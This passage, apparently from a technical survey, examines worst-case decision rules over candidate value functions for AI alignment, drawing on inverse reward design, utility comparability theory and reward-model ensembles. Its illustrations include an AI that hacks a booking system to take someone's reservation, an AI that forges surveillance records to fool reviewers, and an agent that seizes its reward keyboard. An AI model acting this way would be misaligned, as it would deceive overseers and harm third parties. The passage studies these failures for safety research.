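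The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the study's example. In the table above, if the two unknown cells were worth +10 each, the detour would leave Alice 25 points worse off, and the robot could not have learned this from the training world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with this problem.

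The paper lists two further limits. The inference repeatedly solves planning problems, which is too slow for complex worlds. The simple model of Alice's mistakes also treats them as independent, although a real designer may make the same kind of mistake every time.

The immediate follow-up work tried to reduce the uncertainty. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, argued that the original method learns only which behaviour is best in the training world. If the best flight on Alice's training list is a cheap nonstop one in the daytime, the method learns from her reward function that this flight is best, but not whether she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. Their system asks her to choose between reward functions picked to reveal such preferences. With simulated designers, it lost less reward in new environments than the original method did. It planned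 with the average of the posterior rather than the worst case, which is reasonable if the questions settle the preferences that matter. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell describes a related method in which people write a separate reward function for each of several training environments and the system combines them, again planning with the average. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) returned to risk-averse planning.

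In a 2021 interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that building current systems to track uncertainty about their objectives could reduce short-term risks. But he thought the Bayesian inference then available was not good enough for systems that could pose an existential threat. For those, he saw the models in this line of work mainly as a way to find out which research would be valuable, above all research on estimating uncertainty about what people want.

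Large language models have since changed the problem in the lava story. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk given after she joined Google DeepMind, study co-author Dragan (2024) recalls that she used to worry about a robot that is told to clean a room and sweeps away a house of cards because it cannot tell that people care about it. She says Google's Gemini model can now infer that the person probably wants to keep the house of cards. She now worries that developers have no dependable way to build that information into what a system optimises. She thinks simply asking the model is promising, but its answers to moral questions can still flip when the wording changes.

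## Deciding which value functions count as plausible

The guarantees for the worst-case rule all depend on which value functions are in the candidate set. If the set is too narrow, it may leave out the only function that gives a dangerous plan a low score. If it is too wide, every useful plan may have a lower worst score than doing nothing. Researchers have defined plausibility in several ways, usually with an adjustable number that widens or narrows the set.

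### Functions that fit what people do

Huang and colleagues count a reward function as plausible if an expert's behaviour scores within a margin ε of the best possible score under it. In their two-route example, the expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under function A and 70 under function B, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. The expert is 20 points short of the best score under B, so B is plausible only if ε is at least 20. At ε = 25, both functions are plausible and the worst-case rule picks the bottom route. At ε = 15, only A is plausible and the rule picks the top route. If B is the true function, the designers have excluded it by assuming the expert's behaviour was closer to optimal than it was.

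Huang and colleagues also count weighted averages of A and B as candidates, which makes the choice much less sensitive to the margin. An equal mixture scores the top route at 85 and the bottom route at 90, so the mixture is plausible at any margin of 5 or more. For a margin ε of up to 20, the top route's worst score is 90 − ε, so the bottom route wins at any margin above zero.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this approach to other kinds of feedback. For example, if a person prefers one course of events to another, the plausible functions are those that score the preferred one at least as high. The candidate set contains every function that meets all the constraints, so further feedback can only shrink it. Lazzati and Metelli then compare options by their largest possible loss, which is the furthest each could fall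 short of the best option under any function in the set. The bottom route could lose 10 points if A is true, and the top route could lose 20 if B is true. If the robot has to commit to one route, the smaller figure, 10, measures how uninformative the feedback is for this task. Designers who cannot accept a loss of 10 need more evidence about which function is right.

Evidence from several imperfect experts can be better than evidence from one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) intersects the constraints from several demonstrators, each with a separate margin. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, but for every value function that badly underrates the truly best behaviour, at least one demonstrator's behaviour must rule it out. This condition resembles veto coverage, except that in veto coverage the value functions rule out plans. The margins must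 still be right, because a demonstrator who performs worse than the assumed margin can remove the true value function from the intersection.

A strict test of fit can also distort the set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) measures how compatible each reward function is with the demonstrations, including when the data leave part of the environment unknown. A strict test keeps only the functions that are compatible whatever the unknown part is like. If all the data come from one expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the functions it keeps are those under which every action the expert takes earns the highest immediate reward. This excludes ordinary goals such as studying now for an exam next month.

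### Functions with enough probability

The lava robot drew its candidate value functions at random from a posterior, so more probable functions were more likely to enter the set. Huang and colleagues call their approach arguably more robust because it doesn't need a probability distribution over rewards.

Another method is to rank hypotheses by probability and keep those at the top. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that adds the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds a set share, β. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ranking but keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything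 ranked above it. In both papers the hypotheses are models of the world, including how actions lead to reward or harm, but designers could apply the same cut-offs to value functions.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote on whether an action is harmful could go against that member, but the highest estimate of harm that anyone gives can't be lower than the correct member's.

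Engineers who work with neural networks can use a method that takes less computation. They train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer, several times on the same human comparisons, starting from different random weights each time. They treat each resulting network as a candidate value function. The networks fit the training data about equally well but can give different scores to plans unlike anything in it. The method needs no probability cut-off, but it has no step for finding the differences that matter, and any mistake in the shared data can appear in every network.

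### Losing the only dissenter

Suppose the designers of the diamond guard assign a credence of 0.50 to u₁ (video), 0.45 to u₂ (sensors) and 0.05 to u₃ (the diamond's location). They drop every candidate below 10%. This removes u₃, the only function that gives the fake a low score, so the worst-case rule picks the fake. The cut-off looked reasonable because the two remaining functions hold 95% of the credence.

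The other probability-based methods can make the same mistake:

| How designers choose the candidates | When u₃ stays in the set |
|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off on credence | The cut-off is 5% or lower |
| Most probable functions until their combined credence exceeds β | β is 0.95 or higher |
| At least a fraction α of the credence ranked at or above the function | α is 0.05 or lower |
| Independent random draws | 40% chance with 10 draws, 99% with 90 |

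Which value functions pass a fixed cut-off also depends on how finely the designers divide the hypotheses. If they split u₁ into six nearly identical versions, each has a credence of about 0.083, and the 10% cut-off removes all six.

Misleading data can temporarily push the true hypothesis down the ranking, so designers need a much lower threshold than the one in the table to guarantee that it stays in the set. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior probability, that hypothesis stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For a prior of 0.05 and a 1% risk of failure, α has to be below 0.0005, one hundredth of the value in the table.

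Cohen and Hutter prove a related result about events that have never happened, such as the theft of the diamond. For any such event that is simple enough to detect, their agent also considers a hypothesis that matches the truth exactly until the event occurs, after which all reward stops. No past observation counts against this hypothesis, because the event has never occurred. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to a mentor, who may be human. This has an advantage over listing harms in advance, because designers don't have to know how to describe the event. But the proof also applies to beneficial events, so the agent probably won't be the first to cause those either.

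Both papers assume that the true hypothesis has a nonzero prior probability. If designers include neither the true hypothesis nor one close enough to it, no setting of α or β will add one.

### When every useful plan has a critic

A set can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose it contains both the true value function v and its reverse, −v. Every plan scores zero or below on at least one of them, so no plan's worst score beats the zero from doing nothing. Even overwhelming evidence for v doesn't help while −v remains in the set, because the minimum ignores how probable each function is.

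Experts do not behave as if they wanted the opposite of what they want, so a fixed margin can exclude −v, but it can still admit a scaled-down version. Suppose the two-route example has a third option, staying put, which scores 0 under every function. The function −A/4, which is A reversed and divided by four, scores the expert's top route at −25. This is 25 points below the best possible score, the 0 for staying put, so −A/4 is plausible at ε = 25. It scores the bottom route at −22.5, so both routes have worst scores below 0 and the worst-case rule keeps the robot where it is.

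Any margin above zero has this problem if designers allow functions of every size, because shrinking a reversed function enough always brings the expert within the margin. Huang and colleagues also suggest requiring the expert to earn a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, and assume for this version that the reward is positive. That definition excludes −A/4. Putting every candidate on a common scale before applying the margin would also exclude it.

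Value functions that assign very large rewards also cause trouble. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without a bound on the rewards, every available policy in some problems has an infinite worst-case loss. The demonstrations in these problems are consistent with rewards of any size, so a worst-case comparison gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

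Bengio and colleagues used a simulation to test how the size of the plausible set affects results. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain payoffs, and a payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent started with 1,024 hypotheses about the payoffs, one of which was always true. A guardrail blocked any action whose chance of explosion was too high under at least one plausible hypothesis. With α close to 1, the plausible set was small, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, the set was large and the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom exploded but earned little. Over 10,000 runs, the settings in between did about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm. This is discouraging for the worst-case approach, given that the true hypothesis was always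 among those the agent started with.

### "Good" and "judged good"

Better tuning cannot help if the evidence doesn't distinguish the true function from a bad rival. Most evidence about values comes from human judgements. When people judge correctly, a function that scores how good a plan is predicts the same ratings as one that scores how good people think it is, but the second predicts better when people are fooled. Suppose reviewers rate 100 plans and forged footage misleads them about three. A function that scores plans by what reviewers believe can fit all 100 ratings, while the true function fits only 97, so a designer who keeps only the best-fitting functions will throw out the true one.

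In her talk, Dragan gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees the booking and approves, but would have objected if they had known how the system got it. *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar failure. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world includes a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so the person ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one.

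A wide candidate set gives some protection here. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a warning signal: that it means harm has occurred, and that it means someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording system works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so their relative probabilities don't change. If α is low enough, both probably stay in the set. An AI that judges each plan by whichever hypothesis predicts more harm can then avoid tampering with the records, provided the first hypothesis treats tampering as harmful. The protection is strongest before any tampering, because false records produce data that count against the true hypothesis.

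Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent whose operators type its reward on a keyboard. One hypothesis is that reward is whatever number someone enters, and another is that it reflects how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to test which is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would not, because that plan has a low value under the second hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as informal and say they have not settled the matter.

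### Wrong assumptions about human mistakes

To learn values from human judgements, a system needs a model of how people make mistakes, and a wrong model can lead it to confidently rule out the true value function. Suppose the system assumes that reviewers are right about whether the diamond is safe 95% of the time, with independent errors. They then approve a forged video that shows the diamond in an empty vault. That approval has a probability of 5% under u₃, which scores the diamond's location, and 95% under u₁, which scores the video. Each such approval favours u₁ by 19 to 1, and five together favour it by about 2.5 million to 1. If the system's error model instead accounted for the fact that reviewers cannot detect this kind of forgery, approval would be equally likely under either function, and the odds would not change.

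*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which Alice evaluates pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one. Her evaluations fit both her true reward function and one that gives extra reward for vulnerabilities. If the system has information about what Alice believes when she looks at the code, including what she fails to notice, it can sometimes recover her true reward function. In the example, it can do so once she evaluates one more piece of code.

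The ambiguity by itself is less of a problem for the worst-case rule than for a method that picks one function. The ambiguity is linear, so if adding a bonus for vulnerabilities leaves the predicted evaluations unchanged, subtracting it does too. A function that penalises vulnerabilities therefore fits as well as one that rewards them, and if both are in the set, taking the minimum steers the system away from vulnerable code. This only works if the system allows for the possibility that Alice missed the vulnerability. If it assumes that she saw it and didn't mind, it may discard the function that penalises vulnerabilities.

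Dragan makes much the same distinction. She thinks that keeping a distribution over reward functions handles spurious correlations, such as a reward model learning that people like emojis when they liked something else about the answer. But if the feedback is systematically biased, the system will still infer the wrong thing.

### Values that the available concepts cannot express

A system can only consider value functions that it can build from its concepts. Jozdien (2024), in *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, imagines meeting an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A truthful yes or no would not help much, because "soul" is not quite what the altruist cares about. An explanation of animals' welfare and moral status would be more useful. If every candidate value function for this person relied on "has a soul", all of them could leave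 out animal suffering.

People's values depend on things in their own picture of the world, and an AI may use different concepts. Even a concept that seems to match can stop matching as the AI learns. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes a system that pursues a human concept successfully for a while, then learns new abstractions under which the concept could extend in several ways. For example, two readings of "keep the diamond safe" might agree until the system discovers how to make a perfect copy of the diamond. A set of candidate value functions that was wide enough before that discovery may be too narrow afterwards, so designers would have to revisit it as the system learns.

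One proposal is to score each plan by its minimum over every possible reinterpretation of a target. Given an instruction such as "keep the diamond safe", the AI would choose the plan with the highest minimum score. However, an instruction with ten ambiguous terms, each with three meanings, has 59,049 readings, and realistic uncertainty about a target could produce far more than an AI could track. One reply is that an agent that can already plan must have some way to handle exponentially many possibilities, since the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions.

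An AI does not have to list every plausible value function if it can search directly for the one that scores a plan lowest. Huang and colleagues' algorithm does this efficiently for infinitely many functions, although it relies on rewards being weighted sums of known features. But an incomplete search over value functions is more dangerous than an incomplete search over plans, which loses some value when it misses a good plan. If the planner misses the value function under which a plan is terrible, it overestimates the plan's worst score and may carry the plan out. Bengio and colleagues list the efficient search for a cautious but plausible hypothesis as an open problem.

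Another difficulty is that "every possible reinterpretation" of an instruction includes absurd ones, and almost any useful plan is bad under some reading. To get anything done, the AI has to ignore the unreasonable readings, so we still need a way to decide which ones count as plausible.

### Is this the original problem again?

Designers who exclude −v are judging what people could reasonably want. They make the same kind of judgement when they choose which experts to learn from, how far to trust them, or which of the experts' choices were mistakes. A critic can therefore object that the worst-case rule is circular, because it is supposed to spare designers from specifying human values, but they have to make value judgements to build the candidate set.

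The usual reply is that it is easier to specify roughly plausible value functions than the correct one. Alice did not have to know exactly how bad lava is. She only needed some of the robot's candidate value functions to penalize it heavily. This reply is fairly convincing for harms that people can already name, such as theft.

The case for choosing by the worst score is weaker when the choice depends on a function that is only just plausible. Adding a candidate with a credence of 1% barely changes an average, but it can completely change a minimum. Suppose someone proposes u₄, a function that gives great weight to the privacy of people near the vault and scores honest guarding at −1 because it uses cameras. The AI guards the diamond if the designers leave u₄ out of the set, and does nothing if they include it. The designers don't have to say which value function is correct, but they do have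 to decide whether this concern for privacy is reasonable enough to stop the plan. People may find that no easier than deciding how much privacy matters.

Designers can at least test how much the chosen plan depends on such decisions by varying ε, α or the credence cut-off. In the original diamond example, the AI guards honestly at any cut-off up to 5% and fakes the records at 10%, which would give the designers a reason to look closely at u₃ before discarding it. If they had never thought of u₃, the AI would fake the records at every cut-off, and the stable result could wrongly reassure them.

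## Putting the candidates' scores on one scale

The worst-case rule compares scores from different value functions, which is meaningful only after designers decide where zero lies on each function and how much one point is worth. Suppose an AI can leave things as they are, carry out plan A, or carry out plan B, and the candidate set contains two functions, f and g.

| Plan | f | g | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
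| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The rule picks B, but multiplying every g score by 10 makes it pick A. A then scores 10 and 20 and B scores 6 and 50, so A has the higher minimum, 10 against 6. The rescaled g still describes the same preferences, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes neither its ranking of plans nor its ranking of gambles between them. Subtracting 8 from every f score in the original table also makes the rule pick A, since A then scores 2 and 2 while B scores −2 and 5.

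As in the lava example, an AI that maximised a single function would choose the same plan after either change.

### Four remedies

Taylor's proposal sets every function to zero at the expected result of the AI shutting down, which this example treats as the status quo. Subtracting 8 from f gives the status quo a score of −8 on f, so resetting that score to zero adds the 8 back and the rule returns to B. But the reset doesn't correct a change of units. Multiplying g by 10 leaves the status quo at zero on g, so the rule still switches to A.

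Even so, setting the status quo to zero on every candidate limits the effect of an error in units. Multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a loss into a gain, so the error can't make the rule choose a plan that is worse than the status quo on any candidate. It can only affect the choice among the remaining plans.

The remedy requires designers to know what the status quo is worth on each function. This may be hard to estimate, since the result of shutting down includes whatever people do next, perhaps building a different AI. If the status quo were really worth 5 on f, A's gains would be 5 and 2, B's would be 1 and 5, and the rule would pick A. The lava study's reference points raised the same difficulty.

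Designers can fix the units as well by dividing each plan's gain on a function by the largest gain any plan offers on it, so that every function ranges from 0 to 1. A then scores 1 on f and 0.4 on g, and B scores 0.6 and 1, so B wins. Neither of the earlier changes affects this result. The method is close to the bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

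The method assumes that the best plan under f is as good as the best plan under g, so the scale depends on which plans the search finds. Suppose the search finds plan C, which scores 20 on f and 0 on g. C cannot win because its minimum is zero, but it halves every other plan's fraction on f. A now has 0.5 on f and 0.4 on g, while B has 0.3 and 1, so the rule picks A for its higher minimum.

Forged records can distort the scale in this way. In the diamond example, honest guarding scores 6 on video, 7 on sensors and 6 on the diamond's location. Suppose a careless plan scores 7, 7 and 2, and the search also finds a forgery that scores 100, 100 and −3. After each score is divided by the largest gain on its measure, honest guarding scores 0.06, 0.07 and 1, and the careless plan scores 0.07, 0.07 and 0.33. The AI rejects the forgery but picks the careless plan because it scores slightly higher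 on video. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in its usual form ignores options that leave any party below zero, which would exclude this forgery from the scale but not one that scored just above zero on location.

Lazzati and Metelli compare options by their largest possible loss, which is a form of *minimax regret*. This rule finds how far each plan falls short of the best available score on each function, then chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here A falls short by 0 on f and 3 on g, and B by 4 on f and 0 on g, so the rule picks A. Adding a constant to a function doesn't affect the choice, because every plan's score on that function changes by the same amount. Changing a function's units can affect it. If g is multiplied by 10, A's shortfall on g becomes 30 and the rule switches to B, the reverse of what happened with the minimum.

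Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners find minimax regret attractive. A government deciding how much electricity generation to build may face one scenario with heavy spending on hydrogen infrastructure. That spending is the same whatever the government builds, but it can make the scenario the worst for every option, and a plain worst-case rule then considers only that scenario. Minimax regret compares each option with the best option in the same scenario, so the shared cost cancels. In a simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, slightly below the plain rule's 0.343.

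However, a rejected option can change the choice under minimax regret too. Adding a plan that scores 0 on f and 7 on g raises A's shortfall on g to 5 but leaves B's largest shortfall at 4, so the rule switches from A to B. The new plan is itself rejected because its shortfall on f is 10. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this. An added plan has this effect only if it beats every existing plan on at least one function, but a powerful search for high scores is likely to find such plans.

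John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, multiplies the gains over the status quo. Plan A scores 10 × 2 = 20 and plan B scores 6 × 5 = 30, so the method picks B. Multiplying g by 10 multiplies both products by 10 and doesn't change their order. The method still needs a zero point, and it has to exclude plans that score below zero, because the product of two losses is positive.

The product is also not a worst-case rule, because a large gain on one function can make up for a tiny gain on another. A forgery that scored 100 on video, 100 on sensors and 0.1 on location would have a product of 1,000, against 252 for honest guarding. Comparing minimum scores would instead favor honest guarding, 6 to 0.1.

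| Method | Original scores | g multiplied by 10 | 8 subtracted from f | Can a rejected plan change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | B | A | A | No |
| Minimum, zero at status quo | B | A | B | No |
| Minimum, 0-to-1 range | B | B | B | Yes |
| Minimax regret | A | B | A | Yes |
| Product of gains | B | B | B | No |

### What a worst-off rule has to know

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to combine different people's welfare. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described conditions on rules for doing this as limits on the information the rules may use. For example, if adding a constant to one person's utility must not affect the result, the rule cannot use information that depends on the zero point of that person's utility scale.

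d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules are possible under different limits. They consider rules that turn any list of utility functions into a ranking of at least three options, and they impose three basic requirements:

- The ranking of two options depends only on those two options' scores.
- An option that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone ranks higher.
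- Exchanging people's names makes no difference.

If the ranking must also stay the same when we add a different constant to each function and multiply all the functions by one shared positive number, the only possible rule is to add up the scores. If it must instead stay the same when we apply any increasing transformation equally to all the functions, then under two further conditions the only possible rule is *leximin*. This rule compares the lowest scores and breaks ties with the second lowest, then the third, and so on. The first condition is that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence. The second excludes the opposite rule, which always favours the best-off.

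Plan A's scores sum to 12 and plan B's to 11. Subtracting 8 from f lowers the sums to 4 and 3, so A still has the higher sum, but the plan with the higher minimum changes from B to A. Taking the square root of all four original scores instead makes the sums about 4.58 for A and 4.69 for B, so B now has the higher sum. B also keeps the higher minimum, because square roots keep the scores in the same order.

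A rule that judges plans by their lowest score needs *level comparability*, which means that a statement such as "A under g is worse than B under f" must be true or false regardless of the numbers used to write the functions down. A rule that adds up scores instead needs comparable differences, so that a gain of 3 on g counts as smaller than a gain of 4 on f. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if neither levels nor differences are comparable, the first two basic requirements allow only dictatorship, in which the same function always decides. They adapted their result about sums from one by John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty, so the mathematics applies to rival guesses about human values as well as to different people.

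The four remedies avoid this result by dropping the requirement that a comparison of two options depend only on their own scores. To compare A with B, they also use the status quo's score, the best score on each function, or both.

Another approach is to judge levels directly. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, considers comparing utilities with independent norms, one of which could serve as zero. Two such norms would fix both the zero and the units. Suppose people agree that a certain disaster would be equally bad whichever candidate is right, and designers set it to −10 on every function, with the status quo at 0. If f originally gave the disaster −5 and g gave it −10, designers double f, so A scores 20 and 2, B scores 12 and 5, and B wins. The two anchors undo any later change to either function's constant or units. Unlike the best plan in the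 search, they also don't change when the search finds a forgery. However, people have to make the judgement about the disaster, and any mistake in it carries over into the scores the rule compares.

Designers may not need an exact common scale. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier work had concentrated on full comparability and no comparability, and he examined the cases in between. Designers will probably face one of those cases. In the original example, B wins for every multiplier on g below 3 and for every number below 4 subtracted from f. A designer who knows g's units to within a factor of two can therefore choose B without fixing the scale more precisely.

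### Moral theories and hard choices

Levels are harder to compare when the candidates come from different moral theories. If f measures total well-being and g counts rights violations, neither theory determines how much well-being is as good as preventing one violation. Eckersley calls this the exchange rate problem in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He finds it in several proposals for combining theories, including a parliament in which theories vote, weighting theories by probability, and *softmin*, a smoothed version of the minimum.

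His example combines total and average well-being in a weighted sum. A weight that seems sensible for today's population could go badly wrong if technology allowed a much larger population, because the total would grow until the average hardly affected the result. If plans were judged by their minimum score instead, the same growth would let the average decide nearly everything, because the total would rarely be the lowest score.

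Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, have defended scaling each theory so that its scores have the same variance across the options. In the A and B example, f's standard deviation over the three plans is twice g's. If we halve f, A scores 5 and 2 while B scores 3 and 5, so B wins. This method treats the theories equally in one sense, but it gives a theory on which little is at stake as much influence as one on which a great deal is at stake. The result also depends on which options are compared.

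A more basic objection is that some options have no common measure. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice, but the student might still have no preference after learning that he could contribute a little more to the fight. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. Wang argues that AI systems built to optimise cannot recognise them. Any rule that gives each plan a single number, such as its worst score, makes each plan better than, worse than or exactly equal to any other.

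Eckersley favours objectives that can leave some pairs of options unranked. The AI could rank one plan above another only when every candidate scores it higher, which requires no common scale. It would then place A and B above the status quo and leave the choice between them open. This ranking is less complete than the worst-case rule's, but it doesn't depend on arbitrary units.

It also leaves open many choices that aren't hard. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The choice is obvious, but if eating cake is one of the objectives, neither option is better on every objective. Eckersley lists ways to act when the ranking is incomplete, such as asking a person or choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal.

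This objection to the worst-case rule is strongest when the candidates express different kinds of value. If they are instead rival guesses about the same people's values, designers can at least ask those people how a known disaster compares with the status quo.

### The free constant in trained reward models

Reward models for chatbots have the same fault in a form that is easy to overlook. Engineers usually train them on pairs of responses, using the *Bradley-Terry model* of how people choose. For a prompt x and responses y and z, the model assumes

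P(people prefer y to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)),

where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between the two rewards matters. If f gives response A a reward of 10 and response B a reward of 6, it predicts that people will prefer A about 98% of the time. With rewards of 2 and −2, it makes exactly the same prediction. No amount of comparison data can decide between these two versions of f, but they lead the worst-case rule to different choices.

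The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so correcting it on one prompt doesn't correct it on the next. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and median of reward models' scores are "meaningless" if the models have different constants. The problem does not arise with a single model. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and a constant doesn't affect the order.

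In economists' terms, Bradley-Terry training makes differences between scores comparable across models, but not the levels of the scores. In every model, a gap of 4 means a 98% predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, so the models share a unit. That unit measures how reliably people prefer one response, not how much better the response is. Under these conditions, d'Aspremont and Gevers' theorem supports adding up the scores and rules out leximin.

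Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) nevertheless take the minimum over several reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and describe no step that fixes the models' additive constants. They reason that the method is safe as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. But adding a constant can turn any overestimate into an underestimate, so this condition has no definite meaning until someone fixes the zero. The constants may have ended up close together because the models start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same data, but the training objective does not ensure this.

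Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training with a small penalty on the square of r(x, y) + r(x, z), which pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero. In the A and B example, f's rewards would move towards 2 and −2, and g's towards −1.5 and 1.5. The minimum is then −1.5 for A and −2 for B, so the rule picks A, whereas setting the status quo to zero picked B. The penalty makes the minimum definite, but only by assuming that the pair's average value is the same under every model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) similarly sets the average reward of the responses in the data to zero for each prompt before taking the worst case.

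In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt from each response's reward. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so there they sample 64 responses from the model before alignment and estimate the reward that 85% of its responses fall below. Both references represent a good-enough response, so people can check what a score of zero means.

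They then convert each difference into the probability that the response beats the reference, and add the logarithms of these probabilities. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so this is a product rule in which no factor can exceed 1. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Adding the raw rewards rates the two responses equally, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and about 0.45 for the second.

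If the diamond example's scores were gaps of this kind, honest guarding would have a product of about 0.99 and the forgery about 0.05, no matter how high the forgery scored on video and sensors. The cap therefore removes the main weakness of Nash's product. The method assumes that judgements about each property are independent for a given prompt and response.

Models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", have no free constant in their scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine these scores without adjustment. The scores may still not be comparable, since a 90% chance of being harmless and a 90% chance of being accurate need not be equally good.

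### When one candidate makes every decision

Suppose a coding error subtracts 100 from every video score in the diamond example. On video, doing nothing now scores −100, honest guarding −94 and the original fake −88. Each plan now gets its lowest score on video, so an AI following the worst-case rule maximises the video score alone and picks the fake. The fake still scores −3 on location, but that no longer matters because −3 is far above −88. The AI is now optimising a single imperfect proxy, although its designers believe that all three functions affect its choice.

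Wrong units can have the same effect. In a sum, the function with the widest range of scores tends to dominate. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines several rewards to train a medical language model, deals with this by rescaling each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured before training. Under a minimum over gains, the function with the smallest scores dominates. If someone divides g by 10, A scores 0.2 on g and B scores 0.5, and f no longer matters. When every plan involves losses, the function with the largest losses dominates instead. An engineer used to sums who looks only for unusually large scores can therefore miss the function that determines the choice.

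Measuring the scale before the search begins also keeps later forgeries from stretching it. Some training methods instead recalculate the scale from each new group of outputs. *Decomposer* (2026) uses one such method to train a model that turns music into programs. If a search with a worst-case rule recalculated its scale this way, each new forgery could change how the AI compares honest plans.

A single candidate can determine the choice even when its scores are correct. Suppose we add a function h that scores the status quo −20, A −19.8 and B −19.94. The choice between A and B matters little on h, but h gives every plan its lowest score, so the rule switches from B to A over a difference of 0.14. Setting the status quo to zero gives A and B gains of 0.2 and 0.06 on h, which are still their lowest scores. Rescaling to a 0-to-1 range turns these gains into 1 and 0.3, and A still wins because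 its worst score is 0.4 and B's is 0.3. Only minimax regret gives h little influence, because B scores just 0.14 below A on it. This is a good reason to calculate regret alongside the minimum, even if designers do not use it to choose the plan.

A function that is hard to improve can also take up most of an AI's resources. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit raises f by 1 or g by 0.01. The highest minimum comes from putting about 99 units into g and 1 into f. The scores alone can't show whether improving g really is that difficult and important or whether its numbers are small only because of its units. In the second case, nearly all the effort is wasted.

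The simplest check is to record which candidate gives each plan its lowest score. If the same candidate does so almost every time, designers should find out why, though it may just be the strictest. It is normal for a few candidates to determine the choice. Anderson and Zachary show that when a decision consists of n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios (here, candidates) determine the worst-case choice. If the only quantity to set is a security budget, for example, two candidates can determine the choice, however many are in the set.

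Designers can then remove candidates one at a time, and run the rule with each one alone. If one candidate alone always gives the same choice as the full set, the others add no protection on the plans tested. Designers can also shift and stretch each function within plausible limits to see whether the choice depends on an arbitrary scale. For reward models, engineers can score a fixed sample of responses to each prompt and compare the models' averages. If the averages differ by more than the typical gap between responses' scores, the constants probably determine which model sets the minimum.

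Designers can test more directly by using known bad plans. They can score an obvious theft and a known forgery with every candidate, then check that the candidate meant to catch each plan scores it below the minimum for honest guarding. In the example with the coding error, the location function gives the forgery −3 and honest guarding's minimum is −94, so the check fails.

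## Choosing what the minimum is taken over

Even when every candidate value function uses the same scale, designers have to decide how to apply the worst-case formula. A plan usually has many steps, so the AI could take one minimum for the whole plan or a new one at each step. Chance affects how the plan turns out, so the AI could take the minimum before or after averaging over chance. The AI may also learn something along the way, so it could choose either an action or a policy for responding to what it learns.

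### Whole plans and single steps

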